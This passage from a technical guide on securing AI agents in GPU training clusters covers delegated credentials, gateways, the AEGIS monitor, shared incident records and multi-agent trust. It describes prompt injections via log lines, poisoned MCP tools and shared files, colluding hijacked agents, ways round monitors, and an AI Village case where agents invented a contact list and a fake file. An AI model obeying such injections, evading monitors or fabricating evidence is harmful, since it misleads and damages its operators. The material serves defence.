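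Whoever has the power to set the agent's limits should be responsible for what it does within them, so the head of the developer's infrastructure team should sign the approval table and take that responsibility. The on-call engineer should be responsible only for decisions on requests that came with enough time and information to judge. The request form should have a third option, "I can't tell", which leaves the action undone and passes the request to someone who knows the system better. If engineers keep choosing that option for one type of request, the team should rewrite the request or stop allowing the agent to take that action.

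## Enforcing limits on agents that run on the cluster

Ordinary access control alone can't enforce the approval table. A hijacked agent still passes every identity check, because it holds the login tickets, SSH keys and job permissions of the person who started it.

Two features of supercomputing centres make the problem worse, according to Li and colleagues. Centres typically grant file access by user rather than by project, so an agent working for a researcher on three projects can read all three sets of data even when its task concerns only one. The agent also exchanges text with its language model over an encrypted connection that the firewall has to allow. An attacker can hide stolen data in that text, and the traffic will look normal to a network monitor.

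### Credentials that name the person and the agent

The first improvement is to give the agent its own credential that also records whom it is working for, which is called delegated identity. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes how to do this using an existing internet standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. A gateway exchanges the user's login token for one with fewer permissions that names both the user and the agent. The tool that receives this token permits an action only if both the user and the agent are allowed to perform it. An engineer who can delete files can therefore use an agent without giving it that ability, and a junior employee can't gain extra access by going through a more privileged agent.

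*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Microsoft engineers (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026), describes how a cloud network spanning hundreds of data centres controls its agents. Each request carries a "compound identity" that combines the person's token, the agent's identity and the circumstances of the request, such as the incident that prompted it and any time limit. The agent gets only the access that all three permit. The same agent working for the same engineer may therefore be allowed to query a device during an incident but not the next morning.

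This scheme requires the person to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues admit is awkward for incidents after hours. The operations agent in the example exists largely for those hours. The head of the developer's infrastructure team, who already answers for the agent, could instead grant it a few permissions that expire within minutes, and a separate service could keep renewing them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, recommends such renewal for long-running work. Each renewal leaves a record, and the security team can cut the agent off by stopping the renewals.

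### Five layers of permission

After the system establishes who is making a request, it has to decide whether to allow it. In Malik and colleagues' design, every request must pass five checks. The last column applies them to the example.

| Layer | Microsoft's example | For the operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to a security group | The agent must hold a current grant from the infrastructure team |
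| Tool | The agent may use the network-map service but not the device proxy | It may use Slurm but not checkpoint storage |
| Function | It may read device information but not update settings | It may requeue a job but not change the job's code |
| Parameter | It may not name an environment that starts with "prod-" | It may name only jobs in the training queue |
| Context | It may act only during an incident, on at most ten devices | It may requeue only failed jobs, at most twice each |

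Parameter checks, one of the lower layers, accounted for the largest share of refusals throughout the deployment. Agents also regularly tried to use tools outside their remit because they hallucinated abilities they didn't have, so Malik and colleagues consider it essential to refuse anything that the rules don't expressly allow. Their parameter rules match patterns of text, which is fragile. For example, a rule that blocks names starting with "prod-" would let through an environment called "production".

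The team that owns each tool writes the rules for it, in a file that colleagues review before a change takes effect. When Microsoft moved to this arrangement from central control, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 days. The arrangement would suit the example well, because the training cloud could write the rules for its repair interface and the developer those for Slurm. But a tool's owners may know little about security, so Microsoft's central platform team keeps some rules that no tool team can override.

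Agents in this system may read from the core platform and from network devices but may not write to either. To repair something, an agent requests a playbook, a fixed script that engineers have reviewed and tested. The playbook has the narrow permission needed to make the change. The agent can still choose the wrong playbook, but it can't alter a device in a way that engineers haven't reviewed.

Over eight months, the system controlled more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks and recorded no unauthorised writes. It blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that it detected. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and the system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At the 450 agent operations a day in the paper's results, that comes to one or two wrongful refusals daily. (The abstract's "thousands of operations daily" covers playbooks as well as agents.)

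No other design in this section has a comparable record in production, but the absence of unauthorised writes is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents had no permission to write to the most sensitive systems, and the engineers could count only the violations they noticed. The engineers also report no trial in which skilled attackers tried to get past the checks.

### Passing authority from one agent to the next

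Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their rules, which apply to one agent at a time, don't fully handle agents that pass work to each other. For example, if the operations agent asks a second agent to read a long log, the second agent needs some authority but shouldn't receive all of the first agent's.

In the five-plane paper, Tallam proposes that each handover may remove permissions or shorten their lifetime, but never add to them. Let *K*₀ be the set of permissions that the person grants, *K*₁ the set the first agent receives, and so on down the chain. Each set must lie within the one before it, and the last agent may use only what every link has in common:

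*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

If the head of infrastructure lets the operations agent read logs and requeue jobs, and that agent passes only the permission to read logs to a log reader, an attacker who hijacks the log reader can't requeue jobs. Each party signs the permissions it passes on, so an agent further down the chain can't change earlier grants without being detected.

This scheme uses the permissions each link held at the moment of the handover, so if the person loses access an hour later, the agents keep theirs until the grant expires. Short lifetimes help, but at ten requests a second, a credential that is valid for 15 minutes still allows up to 9,000 requests after someone decides to withdraw it. A credential that needs a fresh check after 50 requests allows at most 50, however fast the agent works. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an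 analysis in which limiting credentials by number of uses instead of by time cut unauthorised operations 120-fold.

That earlier paper is mainly about problems that remain even if nobody can hijack an agent. In its worked example, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities. One agent divides up the task, another retrieves documents and a third writes the summary. The retrieving agent can open the main files but not a restricted committee's workspace, which contains a memo about a possible large liability. Refusing access to the memo is correct, but if the third agent presents its summary as complete, the analyst will make a decision in the false belief that nothing relevant is missing. The summary has to state that the agents could not access a relevant source.

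An agent can also learn something forbidden by combining information it is permitted to read. On a training cluster, an agent might be allowed to read how many GPUs a job uses and how long it has run. Together, these figures give a fair estimate of the computation used to train an unreleased model. Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved. A designer can list combinations that agents may not make, and record which sources went into each result so that staff can find every affected result if they later discover a mistake.

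Tallam also reports three failures in a commercial AI platform, none of which involved an attacker:

- A login gateway failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, and silently gave the session access across the platform instead.
- A workspace reported that a user had entered it successfully when the step that should have isolated the user had failed.
- Add-on containers presented valid credentials although nobody had verified the software inside them.

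Engineers fixed the first two faults by making the request fail whenever the narrower access couldn't be set up. For the third, they began building the containers from verified base images. Three cases from one platform can't show how common such faults are, but the first is easy to repeat, because a developer who wants the operations agent to keep working overnight may be tempted to let it fall back on a broader credential when the narrow one is unavailable. In that case, the agent should get no credential and an engineer should be called.

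Most of Tallam's seven requirements follow from these examples. Agents need their own identities, handovers need explicit limits, and the system must check authority every time an agent retrieves data. It must also limit how agents combine sources, keep one record of the whole workflow, and be able to trace results that depended on improper access. The remaining requirement is to decide whether permission must be valid at the start of a task, at each access or when the result is delivered. Checking only at the start would be reckless for a training job that lasts weeks.

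### Where to put the enforcement point

All these rules need a policy enforcement point, a component that can block a request. Three designs from 2026 put it in different places. In Tallam's five-plane architecture, from June, one central service makes each decision, and existing network, identity, endpoint and data systems enforce it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, August 2026) proposes giving each agent a sidecar, a separate program that all its outgoing requests must pass through. In October, Podala Narasimha put one check at a gateway in front of the agent's tools and another inside Kubernetes. Omega, which Bodea, Misono and colleagues built in late 2025 and described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, places the check in a protected layer of the same virtual machine as the agents.

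| Design | Where it can refuse a request | What its designers built and tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam, five planes | Central decision service, backed by four existing kinds of security system | The decision software, with simulated agents and security systems |
| Tran and colleagues, sidecars | Beside each agent | Nothing yet |
| Podala Narasimha, Kubernetes | Tool gateway, then the Kubernetes API server | Sample rules, with no reported tests |
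| Bodea and colleagues, Omega | A more privileged layer of the agents' confidential virtual machine | A working system on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs |

A central service has the most information about an agent's actions. If an agent read a confidential file earlier in the session, the service can block it from sending an outside email now, though either action alone would be acceptable. A central service can also do more than allow or block actions. Tallam's service, for example, can pause, postpone or change an action, reduce the agent's permissions, request input from a person or undo a completed step.

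To use all of this, the service has to intervene at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to recording the result. Most agent software reliably exposes only one of these points, when the agent calls a tool. The central service is also a tempting target, because an attacker who took it over would control every decision.

Tallam tested only the decision software. It calculated the right permissions for all 5,000 random chains of delegation and rejected all 5,000 attempts to add a permission, taking an average of 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. The tests did not show whether real security systems would carry out the decisions in time, or how many attacks on a live agent the design would stop.

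The sidecar works even with agents whose internals the operator can't see or change. It applies fixed rules to simple requests, such as a call to a forbidden tool. Requests whose acceptability depends on circumstances go to a second component that weighs the user's intent, the task and the sensitivity of the data. The sidecar can then let a message through, remove parts of it, block it or ask a person. Its rules come from a control plane that the agent can't reach.

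Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker might mislead the second component by having the hijacked agent supply false context. The design also checks only what an agent sends, not the hostile text it receives. On a bare-metal server, an agent that gains administrator rights could also switch off a sidecar running on the same machine, even if it can't touch the control plane.

The Kubernetes design protects against a mistake in any single set of rules. Suppose a malicious instruction in a log line leads an agent to try to reduce a payment service to zero running copies. Checking whether the agent may use the scaling tool wouldn't stop this, because the same tool handles routine changes. The gateway therefore also checks the requested number of copies and rejects zero. If the gateway is misconfigured and lets the request through, the API server, which handles every change to the cluster,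 rejects it under its own rule. The agent's only network route to the API server is through the gateway and the tools behind it.

A developer who copied the sample rules unchanged would lose some of this protection. The API server's rule, as printed, applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster. In the reference architecture, the request reaches the API server from a tool in another section, so the rule wouldn't apply, although Podala Narasimha's list of components does call for rules that cover the tools too. In a similar but harmless mismatch, the sample gateway rules refuse restarts in development environments, although the paper's own table allows them. Mistakes like these are easier to find by sending a forbidden request than by reading the rules.

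Podala Narasimha also admits that the agent must be able to reach its language model, and that data can leave through this connection. The best protection is to keep secrets out of the agent's view. Tools, not the agent, should hold the passwords, and they should remove keys and personal data from logs before the agent reads them.

Omega is the design to consider when the developer doesn't trust the cloud operator. Agents run at the lowest of three privilege levels inside a confidential virtual machine and have no direct network access. Software at the middle level checks every call to a tool or another agent against policies. When Bodea and colleagues tested Omega with a benchmark of attacks on agents' tools, these policies stopped a range of attacks and the agents could still do their work. Omega also saves time by running many agents in one confidential virtual machine, because starting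 a separate one for each agent took about 18 seconds. The design doesn't protect against physical attacks, side channels or denial of service.

In the example, the operations agent needs access to only two systems, Slurm and the training cloud's repair interface, so the simplest choice is a gateway in front of both. The gateway should run on its own server in the developer's management zone, under the security team's control, so that neither the agent nor the infrastructure team that runs the agent can change the gateway's rules.

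### AEGIS: watching agents on the servers

A gateway sees only the requests that pass through it. A researcher's coding agent can also write a program and run it on a GPU server, where the program can open files and network connections without calling any tool. Li and colleagues built AEGIS to watch for this on Slurm clusters. It works in four stages:

1. **Limits based on the task.** Each agent gets a profile of what its task requires: which files it may read, which addresses it may contact, which programs it may run, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the Slurm job, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

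2. **Monitoring on each server.** A small program in the Linux kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts another program. By default, it sends a signed report every second.

3. **Central verification.** One service compares the reports with the profiles. It also looks for patterns across agents. If one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, for example, the two may be passing data to get round their separate limits.

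4. **Graded response.** For a minor violation, AEGIS uses Slurm to slow the agent down. For a moderate one, it removes access to shared files. It suspends the job after a severe violation, and after a critical one it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four classes of attack. In three, they hid instructions in shared research files, in a temporary folder shared by two users' jobs, or in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, two hijacked agents worked together. On a single server, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically half a second after it began. It also did better than the alternatives on recorded attacks. File auditing, network leak detection and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

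#### What the detection rate depends on

A controlled test gave a less favorable result. Without a database of known attack phrases, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks (75%) and missed the compromised tool. It detected that attack only by matching the tool's output against known phrases. This feature is off by default, and an attacker can often avoid it by rewording the instructions. The 75% figure is therefore more relevant to unfamiliar attacks, but four attacks written by the system's own designers are far too few to establish a rate.

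The quality of the profile matters just as much. Removing any one of the limit on data volume, the check on sensitive files or the comparison across agents let one more attack through. A profile that limited only file paths caught nothing. Li and colleagues advise people to review profiles, including those drafted by a language model, wherever security is important.

AEGIS also responds only after an attack has begun, and between 50 and 519 bytes left the server before it detected each one. That is a negligible part of a model's weights, but a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long. The agent must never be able to read such a key, because even a response within half a second would be too late. Shortening the reporting interval to a tenth of a second cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds but required roughly ten times as much processing.

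#### How much "no false positives" proves

Li and colleagues report no false alarms in tests of six harmless workflows, which contained 42 actions and produced 70 logged events. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is about 7% for 42 actions. At 50,000 actions a day, the figure used earlier to estimate reviewers' workload, a 7% rate would mean 3,500 false alarms daily.

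Even this bound is too low, because actions in the same workflow aren't independent. If the six workflows are the trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 50%, and an exact calculation gives 39%. The real rate may be far lower, but the researchers say their result doesn't rule out false alarms. To support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 harmless actions triggers an alarm, a developer would need about 3,000 independent harmless actions without one. The developer can collect that evidence by running AEGIS for some weeks with its responses switched off.

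#### Using AEGIS in the example

The slowdown seems acceptable for training. The central service used about 0.04% of a processor's time in the single-server tests. In simulations with ten agents, jobs slowed by 0.33% if they mostly calculated and 3.87% if they mostly moved data. Tests that only read files ran 28% slower, so the developer should measure the effect on data loading before installing the monitor everywhere.

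AEGIS assumes that the server's kernel is trustworthy, so an agent with administrator rights could disable the monitor. Researchers who have such rights on the example's bare-metal servers must therefore start their agents from ordinary accounts. AEGIS stops an agent by acting on its Slurm job. This works for a researcher's coding agent if it runs in a separate job from the training run. Otherwise, a single false alarm could suspend hundreds of GPUs. The operations agent runs outside Slurm, in the management zone, so the gateway must enforce its limits. Li and colleagues also note that AEGIS's single central service isn't ready for clusters with thousands of servers.

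### A sample policy for the operations agent

The policy below turns the agent's rows of the approval table into rules for the gateway. The hourly limit is a starting point for the developer to adjust.

```yaml
agent: operations-agent
working_for: head-of-infrastructure
expires: after 15 minutes or 50 requests
default: refuse

allow:
  read_job_log:
    queue: training
  requeue_job:
    queue: training
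    job_state: failed
    earlier_attempts: at most 1
    requeues_this_hour: fewer than 5
  power_cycle_server:
    server_state: idle
    other_servers_restarting: 0
    tampering_suspected: no
  ask_engineer: always
```

By default, the gateway refuses requests to delete checkpoints, open network connections or change the policy itself, because the file doesn't list these actions. When the credential expires, the renewal service issues another only if the head of infrastructure's grant is still in force.

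**An allowed action.** At 2:10 a.m., a GPU memory fault ends job 4127. The agent reads the log, decides to try a restart and asks the gateway to requeue the job. The gateway verifies the credential's signature, its two names and its expiry. It then queries Slurm, rather than relying on the agent, and finds that the job is in the training queue and has failed. The gateway's own records show no earlier attempt on this job and one requeue in the past hour. Every condition holds, so the gateway requeues the job through its own Slurm account, whose password the agent never receives.

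**A refused action.** An attacker who can run jobs on the cluster writes a log line saying that job 4130 has frozen and needs requeueing. The job is actually healthy and running on 480 GPUs. The agent acts on the line and sends a request in the same form as before, with a valid credential and for a function it may use. Slurm stops a running job before requeueing it, so without a further check, permission to requeue would let the agent interrupt any running job. This time Slurm reports that the job is running, so the gateway refuses the request and records the reason. The agent can still ask the on-call engineer to restart the job, and the engineer will see who owns it and how much work is at risk.

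The refusal works only if the gateway gets its facts from a source other than the agent. If the agent supplied the job's state, an agent misled by the attacker's line in the log would pass a false state to the gateway. For the same reason, the gateway should check whether anyone suspects tampering by reading a list that the security team maintains.

Before relying on the policy, the developer should test what happens when one layer is missing, as Podala Narasimha proposes for Kubernetes. A tester can log in as the agent and send the request for job 4130 straight to Slurm. Slurm should refuse it, because the agent's own account has no rights over other people's jobs. The tester should then try to reach the checkpoint storage and the BMCs from the agent's server. If any of these attempts succeeds, a hijacked agent could do the same without going through the gateway.

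## Sharing information among agents, teams and companies

The gateway could refuse to requeue job 4130 because Slurm had the job's true state. Many other security decisions depend on facts spread across several systems, some run by another company. Shared context means the logs, inventories, policies, task records and evidence that people and agents use in common to make these decisions.

### What a security decision needs

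Suppose the operations agent asks to power-cycle an idle training server. Six kinds of record bear on the answer:

| Record | Question it answers | Who keeps it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Which server is this, and what has run on it? | Training cloud for hardware, developer for jobs |
| Current policy | May the agent do this now? | Developer's security team |
| Task and approval records | Which fault is the agent working on, and who approved what? | Developer's gateway |
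| Logs | What happened before the fault? | Developer for Slurm, training cloud for the BMC and network |
| Attestation results | Did the server last start with approved firmware and software? | Developer |
| Open incidents | Does anyone suspect tampering? | Each company's security team |

The gateway can make the wrong decision if even one record is missing. For example, without a record of suspected tampering, it may allow a restart that erases evidence from the server's memory.

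Guo and Tomlinson would add a chain of custody for data, from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights. They argue that operators need automatic logging wherever a system handles data, because models and datasets change too often for occasional audits to track. In the example, this history should also record which servers wrote each checkpoint, so the developer can find the affected copies if a server turns out to be compromised.

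### An alert that crosses two clouds

At 1:40 one morning, the training cloud's monitoring detects that the BMC in one server is running firmware the cloud didn't issue. A training job that uses the server fails soon afterwards. The alert then passes through four handovers and loses information along the way.

1. **Training cloud to developer.** The cloud's repair desk sends a ticket that reads "server needs maintenance". The BMC log stays with the cloud. The developer doesn't learn that the cause may be tampering, or when the firmware changed.

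2. **Developer's ticket to the operations agent.** The agent requeues the job on a spare server. The security team's list shows no suspicion of tampering, so the gateway also lets the agent power-cycle the faulty one. The agent closes the ticket as "hardware fault, resolved", and a guess about the cause becomes a recorded fact.

3. **Infrastructure team to serving team.** Days later, the serving team prepares the finished weights for release. They descend from a checkpoint that the job saved after the firmware changed. The release record contains a hash of the file and the names of two approvers, but no list of servers, so nothing connects the file to the suspect machine.

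4. **Developer to serving cloud.** The serving cloud receives a correctly signed file, and its own servers pass attestation. If the training cloud later confirms the tampering, its notice will give a server's serial number, which means nothing to the serving cloud.

Everyone in this story follows the rules, but the information is still lost because each party passes on only what the next one seems to need and uses its own names for things.

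*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), traces many such failures to handovers in free text. It cites a study in which poor coordination between agents caused roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems. Its main remedy is a form with fixed fields. In its example, a travel agent receives a request with the departure airport left blank, so it asks instead of guessing. A required field for suspected tampering, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, would have made the training cloud's repair desk ask its security team before sending the ticket.

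Forms don't help if the two sides understand a field differently. The developer may use "resolved" to mean that the job is running again, while the training cloud provider may use it only after finding the cause. The contract should define such terms and specify which identifiers an alert must include.

### Context Kubernetes

*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes software that controls which of an organisation's records each agent receives. The paper appeared in April 2026, and a November revision corrected its test results. The software borrows its method from Kubernetes. Administrators specify the arrangement they want, including the sources, the readers and the maximum age of each record, and a program repeatedly compares this with the actual state and tries to correct any difference.

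An agent asks for information by subject, without needing to know where it is stored. Several components handle the request:

- The **registry** keeps track of the available records and sources.
- The **router** works out which sources fit the request. It ranks the results by relevance, age, authority and usefulness to the user, then returns as many as fit within a set length.
- The **permission engine** removes whatever the requester may not read. It also limits actions. An agent must always have fewer rights than the person it works for, so there is at least one thing that person can do and the agent can't.
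- The **freshness manager** marks records as fresh, stale, expired or conflicted. Under the design, stale records arrive with a warning and expired ones don't arrive at all.

#### Approval outside the conversation

Actions fall into four groups. The agent may take actions in the first group freely. The second group needs the user's confirmation in the agent's own interface. The third group is riskier, so it needs approval through a separate channel that the agent can't read or write to, with a separate proof of identity such as a code on the user's phone. The agent can't request actions in the fourth group at all.

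The separate channel matters because a hijacked agent that can see or supply the confirmation can approve its own request. Mouzouni checked the public documentation of four major agent platforms (from Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS and Google) and found that none met all the conditions. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for instance, can ask for approval by email, but the reply returns to the agent's workflow as data that later steps can read.

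In the example, the on-call engineer should answer approval requests in an app that reports directly to the gateway. A reply typed into the agent's chat shouldn't count.

#### What the tests found

Mouzouni built a prototype and tested it on eight documents from a fictional consulting firm. The approval channel passed all eight of its tests, including one with 100 wrong codes, though the tests only simulated the outside channel.

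The access controls did much worse at first. The prototype fetches documents through connectors, small programs that link it to each source, and each connector assigned its own label to whatever it fetched. The sales department's connector had no folder restriction, so it labelled personnel and finance files as open to sales staff. Every permission check passed, but an agent working for a sales representative received at least one forbidden document in 38 of 47 queries.

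With correct labels the leaks stopped. Mouzouni then compared the system with a plain filter that searches everything, drops forbidden documents and keeps the top three results:

| 200 queries, correct labels | Context Kubernetes | Plain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden documents delivered | 0 | 0 |
| Queries with a relevant document delivered, of 134 possible | 105 | 116 |
| Share of delivered documents that were relevant | 23.7% | 23.9% |
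| Empty responses | 44 | 2 |

The zeros in the first row were guaranteed, because the test defined a leak by the same rules the software used to remove documents. The other rows give no reason to prefer the more complicated system, at least with so few documents and a router that chose the right subject area only 63% of the time.

Other parts of the design don't yet work as described. The prototype detects within a millisecond that a source has gone stale, but it doesn't add that information to the documents it delivers, so they are all marked fresh. It also cannot handle contradictions. One query returned two status reports on the same project, "on track" and a later "at risk", with nothing to show which was current. The rule that agents have fewer rights than their users applies to actions but not to reading.

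The developer can therefore start with a plain filter and copy the approval channel. Labels should come from the system that created each record. To test them, the security team can plant a harmless marked record in every restricted source, then have the agent ask for it through its normal route, because testing the permission engine alone would have missed Mouzouni's leak.

### Common formats for logs and tools

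The two clouds and the developer also need to be able to combine their logs. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard that gives security events common field names and data types. According to Agbabian (2024), it consists of a set of data types and objects, a dictionary of attributes and a classification of events. Companies that use OCSF can collect and store their logs as they like, so each cloud could keep its own system and translate events when it shares them.

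OCSF version 1.8.0, from March 2026, added fields for AI activity. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, they cover the model, the number of tokens it used and the roles in an exchange. Tenzir's *ai operation* reproduces the field list, in which the description of the model is recommended and the context of the exchange is optional. That context includes the protocol, client and session. According to lmodel's *MessageContext*, an entry must name at least an application or a service. Two clouds could therefore both follow OCSF even if only one recorded the session in which an agent acted. The developer should make those fields compulsory in its contracts.

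It should also name an OCSF version. AWS, which helped found the project, expected the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to ratify OCSF as a standard by June 2026, but the text was still a draft in late August. ITU (2026) lists a Russian submission on "critical issues" in the draft, and ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposes aligning the draft with OCSF 1.9.0 and repairing its catalogue of event classes.

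The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents use tools. A server lists its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The agent's software gives this list to the language model, sends the model's request to the server and passes back the result. In the example, an MCP server behind the developer's gateway could offer "read job log" and "requeue job". Mouzouni classes MCP as a way of carrying messages, which leaves the rules about who may do what to another layer.

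Both the descriptions and the results of MCP tools can carry prompt injections. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which poisoned tool descriptions on live MCP servers were highly effective against agents. They also cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of MCP tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A developer that picks tools from a public directory may rely on code that no person has reviewed. The operations agent should use only MCP servers run by the developer or its two cloud providers.

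### How shared records leak and mislead

Sharing more information often leads to better decisions. The five companies behind Lablup's cluster found out why start-up was slow only after they put their measurements on one timeline. But an intruder would learn a lot from the same timeline, and everyone who relies on it can make the same mistake.

Language models leak secrets because they are poor at keeping track of who may know what. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which models summarised meetings among several parties and revealed private information roughly 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. They also cite research showing that models get worse at withholding information as conversations grow longer. An operations agent that reads every team's logs could easily put the name of an unreleased model, or a password from an error message, into a ticket for the training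 cloud.

False entries can spread without an attacker. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI systems share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude model to look the list up, that model created an empty file with a fitting name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and each of the four spent more than eight hours over four days looking for it, while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The mistake lasted mainly because the shared folder didn't show who had made the file or why, though newer models might have noticed the mistake sooner.

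An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Suppose an intruder adds a line to the shared incident notes saying that the suspect server has passed inspection. Relying on that note, the operations agent returns the server to service and records that it is safe. A second agent reads both entries and counts them as two sources. Asking another AI model to check offers less protection than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

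*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats in nine categories, one of which is memory poisoning. AI generated the threats and an expert reviewed them, so the list is useful as a checklist but doesn't show how often such attacks happen or succeed.

### Controls on the shared record

Here is how the training cloud's alert could have looked as a shared record:

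```yaml
incident: 0412
source: training cloud, BMC monitor
status: tampering suspected, not confirmed
firmware_changed: 01:40 UTC
server: [hardware serial number, Slurm name]
jobs_since_change: [4127]
checkpoints_since_change: [file hashes]
use_for: [requeue, power_cycle, release_weights]
review_by: 06:00 UTC
if_not_reviewed: keep restrictions, call security team
```

The source comes first because readers need to know who made an observation and on what evidence. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching this information to every shared file and keeping it attached as agents copy or summarise the contents. Investigators can then trace a false statement to its origin and find everything that relied on it. AEGIS's record of which agents touched which files could supply part of the history they need.

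The record contains only short fields, which helps to separate data from instructions. An agent with no power to act can read the raw logs and fill in the fields, and the operations agent then sees only the fields. This leaves much less room for an instruction hidden in a log to reach the operations agent. A false value can still reach it, so the gateway's own checks remain necessary.

The list of uses limits what an agent can read according to its task. An agent deciding whether to requeue a job can see that the server is under suspicion, but it doesn't need the training cloud's full BMC log. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving agents placeholders instead of sensitive values. For example, the operations agent could refer to a checkpoint by a short label, and a separate program would look up its storage address after checking that the request was allowed.

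Old entries need an expiry rule suited to what they record. An approval should lapse when its time runs out, but a warning should stay in force until someone reviews it, or an attacker could wait for it to expire. Agents must also read the current entry whenever they act. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a purchasing agent checks its $20,000 limit only once and overspends after its owner halves the limit.

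Finally, agents must not be able to change the logs of their own actions. In the example, the gateway should write these logs to storage in the security team's account, where it can add entries but not edit or delete them. Each company can also sign its own part of a joint log. The signature stops the company from later denying or quietly rewriting what it recorded, although, as Reid and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the recorded event happened.

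### When agents belong to different organisations

Most of these controls require someone who can impose them on everyone involved. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the rules that all their agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | In the example | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | The developer's own agents | The developer knows where each agent came from |
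| Federated | Several organisations, under an agreement | The operations agent and a repair agent run by the training cloud | The contract and shared systems |
| Open | Nobody | Unknown agents that reach the public gateway | Verification, or none |

#### One organisation

In the singular tier, the developer can impose every control itself. It can require structured handovers, give each agent its own identity and test all the agents together. Joint testing matters because agents that are safe on their own may fail in combination.

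An investigation may still not show which agent caused a failure. The record may be incomplete, or the decisive step may be hard to pick out from a complete record. Better records help with both problems. In a third kind of failure, no step is decisive because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. Reid and colleagues therefore advise naming an accountable person in advance instead of relying on an investigation to find one.

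#### Several organisations under an agreement

If the training cloud replaces its repair desk with an agent, the two companies' agents will start making decisions together. Neither company can inspect the other's agent, and each company's log covers only its own side. To combine their logs, the companies need a shared way to identify agents, signed records from each side and a shared log that reveals any alteration. They also need agreed definitions and a joint plan for data leaks, since neither can take back information once the other has it.

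Joint testing is harder to arrange. A developer without much bargaining power can build a stand-in for the cloud's agent and test against it, but the result depends on how well the developer guesses the real agent's behaviour.

#### Agents with no common rules

The gateway in the example may already be in the open tier. An application builder has signed the developer's terms, but the builder's users may send their own agents. Reid and colleagues warn that companies can misjudge their tier when they design a service for people but customers connect agents to it.

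One recommendation is to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile. An organisation can then either restrict its own agent to narrow tasks or join voluntary schemes for verifying identities. The number of agents that vouch for something is poor evidence, because one person can run thousands. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people.

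The paper's analysis of this tier is partly a forecast. Its consultations with industry showed that companies rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose, let alone with strangers' agents.

#### Problems no single organisation can solve

Technical standards exist for credentials that identify agents, but no widely trusted body issues them. Websites once had a similar problem, which the non-profit service Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free security certificates automatically. Credentials are also hard to withdraw without a central issuer, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might accept them. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly, but this works badly for long-running agents.

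Reputation systems also fail without reliable identities, since an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Large vendors may make this worse by adopting incompatible identity systems. Even a developer and a cloud provider that want to cooperate could then be unable to verify each other's agents.

Organisations with competing interests also have no established place to test their agents together over long periods, so problems such as collusion may first appear in real use. If a poisoned tool spreads through several public directories, no operator can stop it everywhere, and one that tried might be liable for the interruption. Reid and colleagues suggest that standards bodies and public funding could help fill these gaps.

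Human oversight also depends on people being able to follow what agents are doing. They can do so today partly because the underlying models reason and communicate in ordinary language. Training for efficiency could push the models towards forms that people can't read. A developer can't prevent this alone, and the companies that train the models would have to agree to prevent it.

The developer in the example can avoid depending on any of this for now. Its operations agent does not need to talk to unknown agents or use public tool directories, and the public gateway should have no access to the shared incident record.

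## Responding when an intruder or an agent crosses a limit

The shared incident record shows everyone which server is under suspicion, but not who isolates it, what to save first or who decides when training resumes. The developer has to agree on these points with both cloud providers beforehand, because three companies can't work them out during an incident.

On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an intruder or an agent crosses a limit, with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The developer can follow them in order: detect, preserve evidence, contain, recover and report.

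### What counts as an incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may also use it. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as the US government's preferred term. The term doesn't imply superhuman ability. The operations agent in the example fits the agencies' definition of an SI agent.

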